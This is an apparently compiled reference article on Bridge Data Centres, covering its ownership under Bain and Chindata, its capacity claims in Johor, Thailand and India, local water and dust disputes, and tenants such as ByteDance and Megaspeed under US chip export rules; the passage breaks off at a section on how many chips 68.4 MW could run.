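# Bridge Data Centres: Chindata's former international arm in Malaysia, Thailand and India

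## What Bridge does and who has owned it, 2017 to 2026

Bridge Data Centres (BDC), headquartered in Singapore, builds very large data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and India and leases them to technology companies. Its controlling shareholder is the American investment firm Bain Capital, according to a company release that Malay Mail (2026) carried in January. From 2019 Bridge was the international arm of Chindata, a Beijing-based data centre operator, until Bain separated the two businesses after taking Chindata private in 2023. Bain completed the sale of the Chinese business to a Chinese consortium in January 2026.

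### Landlord, server owner, cloud firm, user

An AI data centre involves four parties. The landlord provides the building, power and cooling. The server owner buys machines containing AI chips and installs them in the landlord's halls. A cloud firm sells computing time on those machines, and the user buys that time to train or run AI models. One company can fill several of these roles. A big internet company, for example, may lease a hall and run its own software on its own servers there, so that only the landlord is a separate business.

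At the other extreme, four companies from four countries are involved. Suppose a Singaporean landlord builds a data hall in Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore. A Japanese leasing firm buys servers and installs them there. An Australian cloud firm rents the servers and sells time on them by the hour, and a software company in Shanghai buys some of those hours to train a model. The engineers in Shanghai log in over the network while the chips stay in Johor. This is remote access, which means using chips located elsewhere without taking possession of them. The landlord owns no chips, has its contract with the Japanese firm, and may never have dealt with anyone in Shanghai.

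Bridge provides colocation, which Chindata Group's *Form 20-F*, its 2022 annual report to the US securities regulator, defines as storing and supporting clients' IT equipment in a data centre. A module that Bridge launched in August 2026 with the manufacturer Morong Electric shows what Bridge supplies. It is built on the frame of a 40-foot shipping container and holds supporting equipment but no servers. *Bridge Data Centres and Morong Electric Jointly Launch the World's First Fully …* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) lists transformers, power distribution, backup power, cooling, fire suppression and monitoring. AI has made this equipment harder to provide, because a rack of servers that once drew 10 kilowatts may now draw more than 100.

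For that reason the industry measures buildings by power and rarely mentions floor space. IT capacity is the electric power, in megawatts (MW), that a site can supply to computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Bridge Data Centres' *Who We Are* puts the ratio of total power to computing power at the company's Malaysian sites at 1.21 on average, so a site with 100 MW of IT capacity draws about 121 MW when full.

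Data centre operators count capacity in different ways. Chindata reported separately what was in service, what clients had contracted to pay for and what was under construction. In January 2026, Bridge expected its Malaysian and Thai campuses to reach close to 700 MW of operating capacity that year. In November it announced that it was passing one gigawatt (1,000 MW) in 2026, in a release published by Thailand Business News as *Bridge Data Centres Appoints New Co-Chief Executive Officer* (2026). The larger figure may well include capacity that is not yet running.

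A hyperscale data centre is a very large one, built for one or a few customers who each take many megawatts. An anchor tenant is the customer whose early, large lease makes a new building worth financing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the anchor tenant of the first phase of MY06, Bridge's main campus in Johor. A neocloud is a company that owns or rents AI chips and sells computing time on them, as the Australian firm does in the example above. DCD's *GreenSquare launches first phase of data center campus in Sydney, Australia* describes a real case, in which the neocloud Sharon AI takes capacity from a landlord, GreenSquare.

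The remaining two terms come from US trade law. An export licence is US government permission to ship, re-export or transfer a controlled item such as an advanced AI chip. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of parties that may not receive controlled US goods without such a licence. In the Johor example, both matter first to whoever sends the servers to Malaysia and whoever receives them. The landlord does neither, but its hall stays empty if the servers cannot be delivered.

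### Into Chindata, 2016 to 2020

Two industry veterans, Michael Foust and Kris Kumar, founded Bridge in partnership with Bain Capital about a decade ago, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Canada's La Caisse in talks for stake in Bain's Singapore-based Bridge Data …* (2026). According to Chindata's annual report, Bain set up a holding company, Integral Investments South Asia III, in 2016, which established Bridge in 2017. Bridge started by building data centres from scratch in India and later made acquisitions in Southeast Asia.

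The Chinese business started separately, in 2015. By the end of 2017 its owners were an entrepreneur, Jing Ju, and a subsidiary of Wangsu, a technology company listed in Shenzhen. On 31 December 2018 Bain agreed to buy the business, and it completed the purchase on 26 April 2019, by Chindata's account. Bain Capital (2019) dates the acquisition to May.

Bain now owned two data centre companies in Asia and combined them. A Cayman Islands company, BCPE Bridge Stack Limited, acquired both businesses in exchange for shares, which it issued to Bain's holding entities and to companies belonging to Ju and two other individuals. The combination took effect on 15 July 2019, and Bain announced it ten days later. Each business kept its brand. In April 2020 the Cayman company changed its name to Chindata Group Holdings, which gave Bridge a parent called Chindata. Saying that Chindata bought Bridge is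 a little misleading, because Bain already owned both businesses when it combined them.

At the time of the merger, the group had delivered just over 100 MW of contracted capacity, and Bain wanted more than 300 MW within two years. The group had 440 MW in service by the end of 2021 and 613 MW a year later. Bridge contributed very little of this growth. At the end of 2022, the group operated 20 data centres in mainland China, three in Malaysia and one in India. The Chinese companies through which it ran its mainland operations brought in 93.6% of that year's revenue, so Bridge's share was at most about 6%.

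Chindata's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 30 September 2020. The company raised US$540 million by selling 40 million American depositary shares, each representing two ordinary shares, at US$13.50 apiece (Renaissance Capital, *Bain-backed Chinese data center operator Chindata prices US IPO at $13.50 high …*, 2020). Private placements and an extra allotment to the underwriters brought the net proceeds to about US$712 million. Bain kept more than half of the votes.

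### The buyout, WinTriX and the sale of the Chinese business

The listing lasted a little over three years. Bain and a group of existing and new investors bought out the other shareholders at US$8.60 per depositary share, about 36% below the 2020 price. Maples Group, the law firm that advised Chindata, says the buyout was completed on 18 December 2023 and implied an equity value of about US$3.16 billion. Press accounts often date the buyout to August 2023, presumably because the parties agreed on it then. Chindata's detailed annual reports ended with the listing, and most later figures on Bridge come from its own announcements or from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters.

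After going private, the group became WinTriX DC Group, and Bain then separated Bridge from the Chinese business again. At first, both businesses stayed within WinTriX. Reuters reported in May 2025 (in an article The Standard ran as *Bain Capital to sell China data centre business likely valued at over …*) that Bridge was still WinTriX's unit for operations outside China, and that Bain meant to keep control of it while selling the rest. The credit rating agency Fitch had cut WinTriX from BBB to BB that February, mainly because the group was turning towards investment overseas, which Fitch considered a riskier business. Fitch also cited slower demand and stiffer competition in China.

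Bain Capital (2025) announced on 10 September 2025 that WinTriX had agreed to sell all of its Chinese operations to a consortium led by Shenzhen Dongyangguang Industry, an industrial group also known as HEC. The other investors included insurance companies and local government funds. Bain valued the deal at US$4 billion and called it the largest in the history of China's data centre industry.

彭 and 张 (2025), in *东阳光集团领投秦淮数据*, a China Securities Journal report, gave the deal's cash price as 28 billion yuan, or about US$3.9 billion at the time. Zhang, Wu and Woo of Reuters cited a company spokesperson who put the enterprise value at about 36 billion yuan. Enterprise value normally adds a business's net debt to the value of its shares, which would account for the gap, and Bain's US$4 billion evidently refers to the smaller sum. The business sold had made a net profit of 1.31 billion yuan in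 2024 on revenue of 6.05 billion, so the consortium paid about 21 times its 2024 profit.

Bain's reasons for selling are uncertain. Young, in *Bain sells China data center operation to domestic buyer for $4 billion*, suggested that it may have felt pressure from China's preference for domestic owners of telecommunications infrastructure. Chindata's annual report offers some support for this. Chinese rules capped foreign ownership of such services at 50%, and the group had to run most of its mainland business through contracts with Chinese companies in which it held no shares. But those rules were already in force when Bain bought the business in 2019, and a good price in a rising market is reason enough for an investment firm to sell after seven years. Bain's announcement stressed the return on the investment and its plans to expand data centres in Southeast Asia, Europe and North America.

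The sale closed in January 2026. Five months later the consortium's listed company, which held 30% of the vehicle that bought Chindata, proposed to acquire the other 70% by issuing new shares worth about 8.05 billion yuan. The draft terms, in 东阳光's *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易报告书（草案）摘要* (2026), list eight subsidiaries that make up Chindata today and four more that joined after the valuation date, but do not include Bridge.

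### What the separation changed

In 2022 Bridge's parent was Chindata Group Holdings, which had its executive offices in Beijing's Chaoyang district and earned nearly all of its money in mainland China. Bridge no longer has a Chinese parent. It presents itself as a Singapore company with Bain as its controlling shareholder, and the Dongyangguang consortium now owns Chindata.

Bain controlled Bridge in 2017, held the majority of votes in its listed parent and led the buyout. It kept control of Bridge after Chindata, the Chinese business, changed owners.

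Bridge has since left Chindata out of its public account of its history. The timeline on its website lists Bain's investment in 2017 and Bridge becoming "a portfolio company under Bain Capital" in 2019, but omits the merger that year. The same page refers to Bain's "sister" data centre platforms in China, Europe and the United States, alongside a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030. The release of 20 January 2026 repeats the target but omits China from the list.

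A sale of shares in a group of mainland Chinese companies does not in itself alter a lease on a hall in Johor, which binds the tenant and the company that owns the hall. Chindata's large clients typically signed for five to ten years. The first building at MY06, with 19 MW, was ready in October 2022, so a tenant on typical terms would hold it until at least late 2027, whoever owned Chindata. The separation therefore gives no reason to think that Bridge's customer base became less Chinese in January 2026. Any such change would have come from Bridge signing new customers.

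### Who runs Bridge

Much of the management also carried over. Eric Fan, sole chief executive at the start of 2026 and now co-chief executive, was previously Chindata's chief operating officer. The president, Sandy Xiao, was president of Chindata Group and before that worked in finance for the Wangsu group, according to Bridge Data Centres' *Our Leadership*. The chief technology officer, Zhang Binghua, ran data centre strategy at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and the chief commercial officer, Yong Zhong Zhu, also worked there. Gregg Charalambous, who works on site selection and design, came from Microsoft. The chief financial officer, Zoe Zhuang, previously worked at IBM and KPMG.

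People from Bain hold the other senior posts. Kevin Guan, the chief investment officer, was a managing director in Bain's private equity business. On 3 November 2026 Bridge announced that Drew Chen would join Fan as co-chief executive. Chen had been a senior partner at Bain and a founding member of its Asia-Pacific private equity team. He had spoken for the firm when it announced the sale of Chindata and when Bridge rebranded in January. Bain, which owns Bridge, was trying to sell a large minority stake in the company at the time of his appointment.

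## Building in Johor, Thailand and India, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Bridge bought its first Malaysian sites, two existing data centres in Cyberjaya, a technology township near Kuala Lumpur, from the state investment fund Permodalan Nasional Berhad. It renamed them MY01 and MY02. Together they had 20 MW of IT capacity, according to the press archive of Bridge Data Centres (2026). In India, where the company had started, it had one site at Navi Mumbai, outside Mumbai.

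In February 2021 Bridge announced a third Malaysian site, MY03, in the Bukit Jalil district of Kuala Lumpur. It was planned to have 16 MW of capacity and open in the second quarter of 2022, but Bridge later postponed the opening to the end of that year.

In November 2021, Bridge broke ground on MY06, a campus of three buildings at Sedenak, in Johor. Mingtiandi, a property news service, put its capacity at about 100 MW, while Bridge's other sites totalled 56 MW. Chindata had already told investors that one client would take at least 80 MW.

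Construction of the first building took 314 days. When it opened on 20 October 2022, the company said the full project would total 110 MW on 38 acres, with ByteDance as anchor tenant. MIDA's *Bridge Data Centres And Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022) reports that the head of Malaysia's investment agency recalled chairing several meetings to sort out electricity, land and water for the site. At the time, Bridge planned to build another 100 MW across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand over the next five years, but it has since started building several times that much in Malaysia alone.

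Bridge entered Thailand at about the same time but on a far smaller scale. In late 2021 Chindata was in final talks to acquire a site in Bangkok. The resulting data centre, BKK01, had 450 kW running when Bridge announced it and room for another 5 MW. Bridge's website dates the announcement to February 2021, but the text mentions construction at MY06, so it more likely dates from 2022.

### Why Johor grew

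Johor had only 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021. Neighbouring Singapore had stopped allowing new data centres in 2019, when data centres were using 7% of its electricity. Operators then moved to Malaysia, where land was cheap and power abundant (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*). Singapore lifted its ban in January 2022 but limited new capacity. Its first selection round awarded four winners a total of 80 MW, less than the capacity of MY06 alone. The 80 MW figure comes from DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle*, a market study of Singapore, Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands.

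The Malaysian government also made building easier. In 2023 the national electricity utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), began a fast-track scheme to cut the wait for a grid connection from more than three years to 12 months. Federal and state agencies offered tax breaks and quicker approvals, and in January 2025 Johor signed an agreement with Singapore on a joint special economic zone.

AI gave Johor a second source of demand, in addition to the demand Singapore turned away. Online games, video and payments need a data centre close to their users, who notice delays. Training a language model is a long computation on a fixed body of data, so it makes little difference whether the data centre is 20 or 5,000 kilometres from the engineers. Johor could therefore compete for this work with sites anywhere in the world.

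Growth figures for Johor vary widely because they cover different stages of development. Chandler gives more than 1,500 MW for 2024, citing DC Byte. But in mid-2025 DC Byte counted 5,775 MW, of which only 487 MW (8%) was in operation, with 324 MW under construction, 1,473 MW committed and 3,491 MW at an early stage. The 2024 figure must therefore have included much unbuilt capacity. By November 2025 the state had approved 51 facilities worth RM182.96 billion (about S$59 billion), according to Asia News Network's *‘Lesson’ for Malaysia’s Johor*.

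Bridge came second in DC Byte's 2025 ranking of colocation companies in Singapore, Johor and Riau, with 126 MW in operation. AirTrunk had 128 MW, DayOne (which grew out of China's GDS) 116 MW, Equinix 98 MW and Princeton Digital Group 60 MW. All of Bridge's 126 MW was in Johor, where it made up about a quarter of the capacity in operation.

In January 2026 Bridge called itself the largest data centre platform in Southeast Asia by live capacity. The claim is plausible, since Bridge also had sites around Kuala Lumpur and in Bangkok that the ranking left out. Its rivals were also growing quickly. DayOne raised another RM15 billion for Johor in October 2026, doubling its bank financing there to about US$7.3 billion.

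### MY07, Chonburi and Banting

Bridge's second Johor campus, MY07, is at Ulu Tiram, on land it bought from the developer Paragon Globe in 2024. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2024), a law firm that advised Bridge on buying land from Paragon in Johor Bahru, gives a price of RM238.32 million. Caillavet (2024) reported in *Bain-Backed Bridge Data Centres Signs 400MW Power Deal for New Malaysia Facility* that TNB agreed in December 2024 to supply the campus with 400 MW of electricity. Bridge and TNB also signed a renewable energy contract.

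According to *Bridge DC*, an entry in Baxtel's data centre directory, the first two buildings looked complete by September 2025 and are now operating. A second phase was under construction in 2025 and 2026. The remaining buildings that Bridge advertises would go on a cleared plot to the west.

In April 2025 Bridge announced it would spend US$1.2 billion over three years on a campus of up to 200 MW in Chonburi, an industrial province southeast of Bangkok. The campus, QHI01, covers about 16 hectares, and Thailand's Board of Investment has approved it.

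Bridge also bought land in Cyberjaya, near Kuala Lumpur, for an extension of MY02 that would add about 87 MW in three phases, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2025). It planned another 100 MW at Southville City, a township south of the capital, but Baxtel lists both of Bridge's projects there as cancelled.

Bridge then turned to Banting, near Kuala Lumpur's international airport. In January 2026 it agreed to pay RM740.68 million (about US$180 million) for 136 acres in an industrial park, The Edge's *IOI Properties selling industrial land in Banting to data centre developer* (2026) reported the following week. Baxtel's *Bridge DC* entry for Banting shows the structures of two three-storey buildings going up by October. Bridge has not named a customer for them.

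In March, Bridge Data Centres announced a plan to invest S$3 billion to S$5 billion in Singapore, in a release carried by W.Media as *Bridge Data Centres plans major investment with global partners* (2026). The plan includes an agreement to develop a hydrogen power plant on a barge, though the agreement is still only a memorandum.

### How much of the capacity exists

Bridge advertises "over 1.8GW" in Malaysia at the top of its web page *Malaysia*. The page lists 98 MW for MY01 and MY02 together, 48 MW for MY03, 508 MW for MY06 and 374 MW for MY07. These add up to 1,028 MW, leaving more than 770 MW that the page does not assign to any campus.

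Banting is not on the list and could explain most of the gap. Baxtel puts MY07's lot at 68 acres. If that covers the whole campus, Banting would hold about 750 MW at the same density. This is a guess, because Bridge has not published a capacity for Banting. If it is right, the 1.8 GW includes buildings whose frames were still going up in October 2026.

The planned capacity of MY06 has grown almost fivefold since 2022. The original plan had three buildings averaging about 37 MW each, and the current one has 15 averaging 34 MW, so the increase comes from the twelve added buildings. At the original spacing, 15 buildings would need about 190 acres, five times the size of the site that Bridge described at the opening.

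Bridge has also raised its stated capacity for MY07, from "up to over 200MW" of computing load in September 2025 to the 374 MW it now advertises. At the average ratio of total power to computing power that Bridge reports for Malaysia, 1.21, a full campus of that size would draw about 450 MW. TNB agreed in 2024 to supply 400 MW, so Bridge would need either a more efficient campus than its average or more electricity.

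None of these totals separates running capacity from plans. DC Byte, an outside source, counted 126 MW live at Bridge's Johor sites in mid-2025. Adding the original Cyberjaya buildings and the first 16 MW at MY03 brings Malaysia to about 160 MW. In January 2026 Bridge forecast nearly 700 MW in operation that year, which would require it to add more than 500 MW in about 18 months. Bridge builds quickly and had several sites under way, but it has not published live capacity by campus, which would show whether it met the forecast.

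The gigawatt that Bridge announced through Thailand Business News in November is suspiciously close to the 1,028 MW on the Malaysian page. If the two figures have the same basis, the gigawatt includes capacity planned for unfinished buildings and empty land.

Even less information is available on contracted capacity. Chindata's figure of 80 MW for the first client at MY06 dates from 2021, and Bridge gave no number when it cited "record contracted capacity growth" in March 2025.

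| Site | Earlier figure | Bridge's current figure | State of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MY01 and MY02, Cyberjaya | 20 MW (2018) | 98 MW | Two original buildings; three-phase extension at MY02 |
| MY03, Kuala Lumpur | 16 MW (2021) | 48 MW | Third of four buildings under construction, fourth planned |
| MY06, Sedenak | 110 MW (2022) | 508 MW | First building open since October 2022; 15 buildings advertised |
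| MY07, Ulu Tiram | Over 200 MW (2025) | 374 MW | First phase running, second under construction, rest only advertised |
| Banting | None | None | Two buildings under construction in October 2026 |
| BKK01, Bangkok | 0.45 MW live, 5 MW to come | None | Running |
| QHI01, Chonburi | Up to 200 MW (2025) | None | Under construction in March 2026 |
| BBY01, India | None | None | Existing site, no details |

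Bridge's operations in Thailand and India are small compared with those in Malaysia. Bridge Data Centres' *Thailand* gives no capacity for either Thai site. On the company's earlier figures, the two would total about 205 MW when finished, a fifth of what it lists for Malaysia, with QHI01 providing nearly all of the Thai capacity. Even QHI01 is modest by Thai standards. Thailand had 42 data centres with 3,400 MW of computing load in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026). That total probably includes many unbuilt projects, since the country had only about 350 MW in 2024.

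Bridge has one site in India, BBY01 in Navi Mumbai. Bridge Data Centres' *India* gives no size, opening date or tenant for it. A rough estimate of its capacity in 2021 is 20 MW, which is what remains of Bridge's 56 MW outside Johor after subtracting 20 MW for Cyberjaya and 16 MW for MY03. Bridge advertises the site as "AI-ready" with immersion cooling, in which servers sit in liquid, but it names no AI customer, chip or installation there, and no AI use of the site is documented.

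### Water, power and dust

Johor officials were uneasy about the boom before residents held street protests. Johor Bahru's mayor, Mohd Noorazam Osman, said at an investor conference that "we do not have enough water and power", Chandler reported in April 2025. Late that year, the state banned two categories of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day.

The first public protest in Malaysia against a data centre took place on 7 February 2026. More than 50 people gathered at a building site in Gelang Patah, in southern Johor, to demand compensation for harm and an end to the dust, according to the South China Morning Post's *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces backlash as residents protest*. Some could no longer dry laundry on their balconies. The site belongs to ZData, a Chinese operator, not to Bridge.

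W.Media's *Johor data center to tackle dust pollution following protest* (2026) reported that the master developer agreed to put up more hoardings and netting and to plant exposed slopes. ZData replied that some of the dust might come from neighbouring land and that it would use only reclaimed water to cool its servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Gelang Patah data centre allays dust, water concerns* (2026).

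The complaints spread to other districts and nuisances. In March, *Residents in Malaysia’s Johor choke on dust, noise* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported from a hillside village in Pasir Gudang. By November, homeowners were objecting to the transmission towers that feed the data centres and worrying that nobody would buy their houses. *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (Mustaffa, 2026) notes that scientific evidence does not establish a health risk at the distances in question. Later that month, Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, responded to concerns about water and electricity by promising not to sacrifice residents' welfare for investment (Berita Harian, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*, 2026).

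Bridge's main response to concerns about water use is a treatment plant it has announced for MY07. The plant takes treated effluent from a nearby sewage works, filters it through membranes and uses the water for cooling. This addresses the concerns directly, because the cooling water does not compete with household supply. *Developers are rethinking data center design* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Kevin Guan, the company's chief investment officer, told a conference in September 2026 that Bridge returns the clean water it does not use to the community. Bridge's account of the plant does not cover MY06, its larger campus.

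Bridge told Reuters that solar energy provides more than half of the electricity at its Johor sites, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*, which Tuoi Tre News carried in July 2026. Because data centres run all night, this presumably refers to solar power that Bridge buys under contract over a year, not to the electricity that reaches the sites at any given hour.

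Electricity use in Peninsular Malaysia rose 11.5% in the year to April 2026, and a 50.5% rise in gas-fired generation met most of the increase, according to Asia Real Estate Summit's *What Johor’s data centre boom means for those living beside it*. Bridge has tested a diesel substitute made from waste for its backup generators and says the fuel cuts emissions by up to 90%.

In Chonburi the objections are to Bridge specifically. In October 2025 the company signed a ten-year contract with Eastwater Stecon Utilities for industrial water, starting in May 2026. The contract covers 3.3 million cubic metres a year, or about 9,000 a day. Eco-Business' *Data centre surge in Thailand sparks water and air pollution concerns*, a reprint of Mongabay's *Thai data center boom sparks fears of water shortage, air pollution* (2026), estimates that 36,900 local residents use the same amount. Subcontractors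 building the pump station told Mongabay that the campus would need about 12,000 cubic metres a day, a third more than the contract covers.

The contracted amount is only about 0.5% of the 658 million cubic metres of water that Thailand's eastern industrial zone, which covers Chonburi and two neighbouring provinces, needed in 2022. But parts of Chonburi are already short of water, and Mongabay counted at least 11 new data centre projects in the province. Sarayuth Sonlacksa, a crab farmer ten kilometres from QHI01, expected more wastewater and more competition for water, which industry in the district already tends to win.

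The lack of information is harder to excuse. Pudit Thamphayun, who heads the subdistrict where Bridge is building, had not seen an environmental impact assessment and did not know of any survey of residents. The campus is beside a canal where people fish, and it is unclear how Bridge will dispose of its cooling water.

Bridge called the supply sustainable when it signed the contract, but it did not answer Eco-Business' questions, which Mongabay's reporters had put in writing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bridge Data Centres hat nicht geantwortet*, part of a tracker of company responses, lists Bridge as unreachable and Bain as not having responded.

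Sahassawat Kumkong, an opposition member of parliament from Chonburi, has since called for a parliamentary committee on regulating data centres, according to Reccessary. In October 2026, a month after Thailand suspended work on 49 data centres, a government committee announced minimum requirements for location, land use, fuel storage and water management. The committee plans to sort data centres into seven tiers by power demand, and new applications may open in early 2027 if the cabinet agrees.

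## Which companies used the Malaysian sites, 2022 to April 2026

### ByteDance at MY06

Bridge named ByteDance as its anchor tenant when the first building at MY06 opened in October 2022, and has said much less about its customers since. At the opening, Teresa Tan, ByteDance's director of public policy for Southeast Asia, spoke of secure online services for users around the world. Bridge's release, *Bridge Data Centes and Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022), attributes the demand for such buildings to cloud providers and digital media and does not mention AI. It describes the building and its power supply but not the servers, and ByteDance may have installed AI chips at MY06 later.

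ByteDance accounted for 81.7% of the revenue of Bridge's parent, Chindata Group, in 2020, 83.2% in 2021 and 86.3% in 2022, according to the group's annual report. These figures cover the whole group, and subsidiaries outside mainland China earned only 276 million yuan of its 4.55 billion yuan in revenue in 2022. Customers other than ByteDance paid the group about 620 million yuan that year, so Bridge could in theory have earned all of its revenue from them. Bridge's buildings are a better guide to how much it relied on ByteDance.

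Chindata's filings cover MY06 up to mid-2023. They refer to "the anchor client", which is almost certainly ByteDance, since Bridge used the same word for ByteDance at the opening. In March, Chindata Group (2023) reported that the first building served this client and that it had shown "interest" in the third (meaning substantial negotiations towards a binding contract). MY03, in Kuala Lumpur, served another customer, which Chindata called only its "key international client".

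By the end of June, Chindata Group had put the second building at MY06 into service, again for its anchor client, ByteDance. On the earnings call, it said the building was 42 MW and the client was already using 76% of that. With the 19 MW in the first building, ByteDance had 61 MW. Chindata had told investors in 2021 that one client would take at least 80 MW at the campus, so ByteDance probably took some or all of the third building too. Chindata also listed a fourth building, of 12 MW, for delivery from early 2024.

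After that, there are no filings to rely on. Trackers such as DC Byte and Baxtel follow the construction and capacity of later buildings, but a finished building doesn't show who rents it, so the evidence about tenants comes mostly from press reports.

### What US law allowed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Computing power is now expressed as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800 and H800, versions for China that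 didn't need a licence.

The department restricted those chips too in late 2023, and Nvidia designed another set, including the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. More important for Malaysia was another part of the 2023 rules, which required a licence to supply the controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A seller would need a licence to supply ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary with these chips for a hall in Johor, just as it would for a delivery to Beijing.

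No general licence requirement applied to renting out chips remotely, because the customer did not receive them. A cloud firm with no Chinese parent could buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia and sell time on them to a Chinese company.

There were exceptions. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a licence could be necessary if a supplier knew that a Chinese customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Serving customers in China remotely is also "not necessarily illegal", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, but it can be unlawful if the cloud firm is acting for a Chinese company. A cloud firm under hidden Chinese ownership would be in the same legal position as ByteDance buying the chips itself.

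In January 2025 the Biden administration issued much broader chip export rules, including a licensing system for data centre operators. The Trump administration abandoned them in May, and by the end of the year it was allowing sales of one strong chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. The newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits (The Decoder, *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*). Chinese companies could lawfully use them only by renting them abroad.

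### The Aolani cluster

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, on a plan to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Each system is a rack of 72 chips, so the cluster would have about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. ByteDance wanted them for AI research outside China and for its customers around the world, according to Tanna and Christy of Reuters, who summarised the report.

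Aolani would own and operate the machines, and ByteDance would use them. The supplier is Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. If Aolani is not a Chinese company, each step was lawful at the time. Aolani told Reuters it followed all export rules and meant to serve many companies in Asia and elsewhere. Nvidia had no objection and said it reviews every cloud partner before approving it.

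The hardware would probably cost more than US$2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani was then running. A firm of that size could hardly finance the purchase without a commitment from a large customer. In that case ByteDance would be paying for most of the cluster over time without owning any of it.

No source places the cluster at a Bridge site. Its 500 racks would need about 65 MW, close to the 68.4 MW Bridge had to reassign in the same months. But any cluster of this size needs roughly that much power, and Bridge gave the space to a different company.

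### Megaspeed and Zenlayer

The previous customer for the 68.4 MW was Megaspeed International, a neocloud registered in Singapore. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, traces Megaspeed to the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. In 2023, 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. That November, a company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, took ownership of it, and Tan became chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner.

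At the end of 2023 Megaspeed had US$5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least US$4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia, and it did not explain where the money came from. The imports included around 136,000 chips, according to customs data, more than half of them Blackwells, and made Megaspeed Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, was among those renting from Megaspeed.

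The US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was really Chinese-owned and whether it had smuggled chips into China, and Singapore opened its own inquiry. Some of the suspicion comes from US officials, who told the New York Times that inspectors visiting Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 found Nvidia servers still sealed in crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Megaspeed made most of its early purchases through Aivres, the supplier in the Aolani plan. Aivres is an American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer that Washington had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military.

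None of this proves smuggling. Servers may sit in crates because the hall is not ready, and Aivres could lawfully sell to a Singapore company. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold, but found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Megaspeed denied all the allegations and said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia said it had inspected Megaspeed's sites several times, had accounted for all the chips, and had found no Chinese shareholders. Through April 2026 the case against Megaspeed rested on allegations. Its addition to the Entity List that November restricted what it could receive, but was not a court ruling.

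Megaspeed rented space at Bridge's facilities, which were its largest site by far and where Nvidia saw "vast quantities" of AI servers in autumn 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*. In February 2026 Bridge wrote to the banks behind a recent US$2.8 billion loan that it had replaced Megaspeed with Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, which had taken all 68.4 MW earmarked for Megaspeed. Bridge gave no reason in the letter. People who knew its contents described it to Bloomberg, which published the story in April. Bain, Bridge and Zenlayer declined to comment, and Megaspeed did not reply.

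The obvious explanation for the change is a wish to avoid trouble with Washington. Tom's Hardware suggested that Bridge wanted to show its lenders that it did not work with suspected smugglers. That may be so, but a landlord that loses a tenant this large would have to tell its banks anyway, because its loans depend on steady rent. Bridge was also about to ask for much more money. In March it was in talks to raise US$6 billion for Thailand and to increase the Malaysian loan to at least US$5 billion. Faisal (2026), in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*, reports second-hand that American banks tightened their terms over the affair.

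Bridge acted well before at least one other landlord, DayOne. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, still had 18 MW at DayOne in November 2026, and DayOne moved to end that contract only after the blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

The Bloomberg story does not name the campus. If MY06's first three buildings reached the planned 110 MW, the fourth would have brought the campus to about 122 MW, nearly all of the 126 MW DC Byte counted at Bridge's Johor sites in mid-2025. ByteDance had at least half of that. MY07's first buildings looked complete in September 2025, shortly before or around the time of Nvidia's visits, so Megaspeed's servers may have been there, but this is only a guess.

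What happened to the servers afterwards is unknown. Free Malaysia Today raised the question in April, and Nvidia would not say whether it had visited the site in recent months. The servers may have moved to another hall, or stayed in place under a new owner or operator. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The report makes it more important to know where the servers went, but it does not show that the Shanghai chips had ever been at Bridge.

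### How many chips 68.4 MW could run

The lease gives a rough upper limit on the hardware that could have run in Bridge's halls. Megaspeed advertises Nvidia's GB200 system, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that draws about 130 kW. At that rate:

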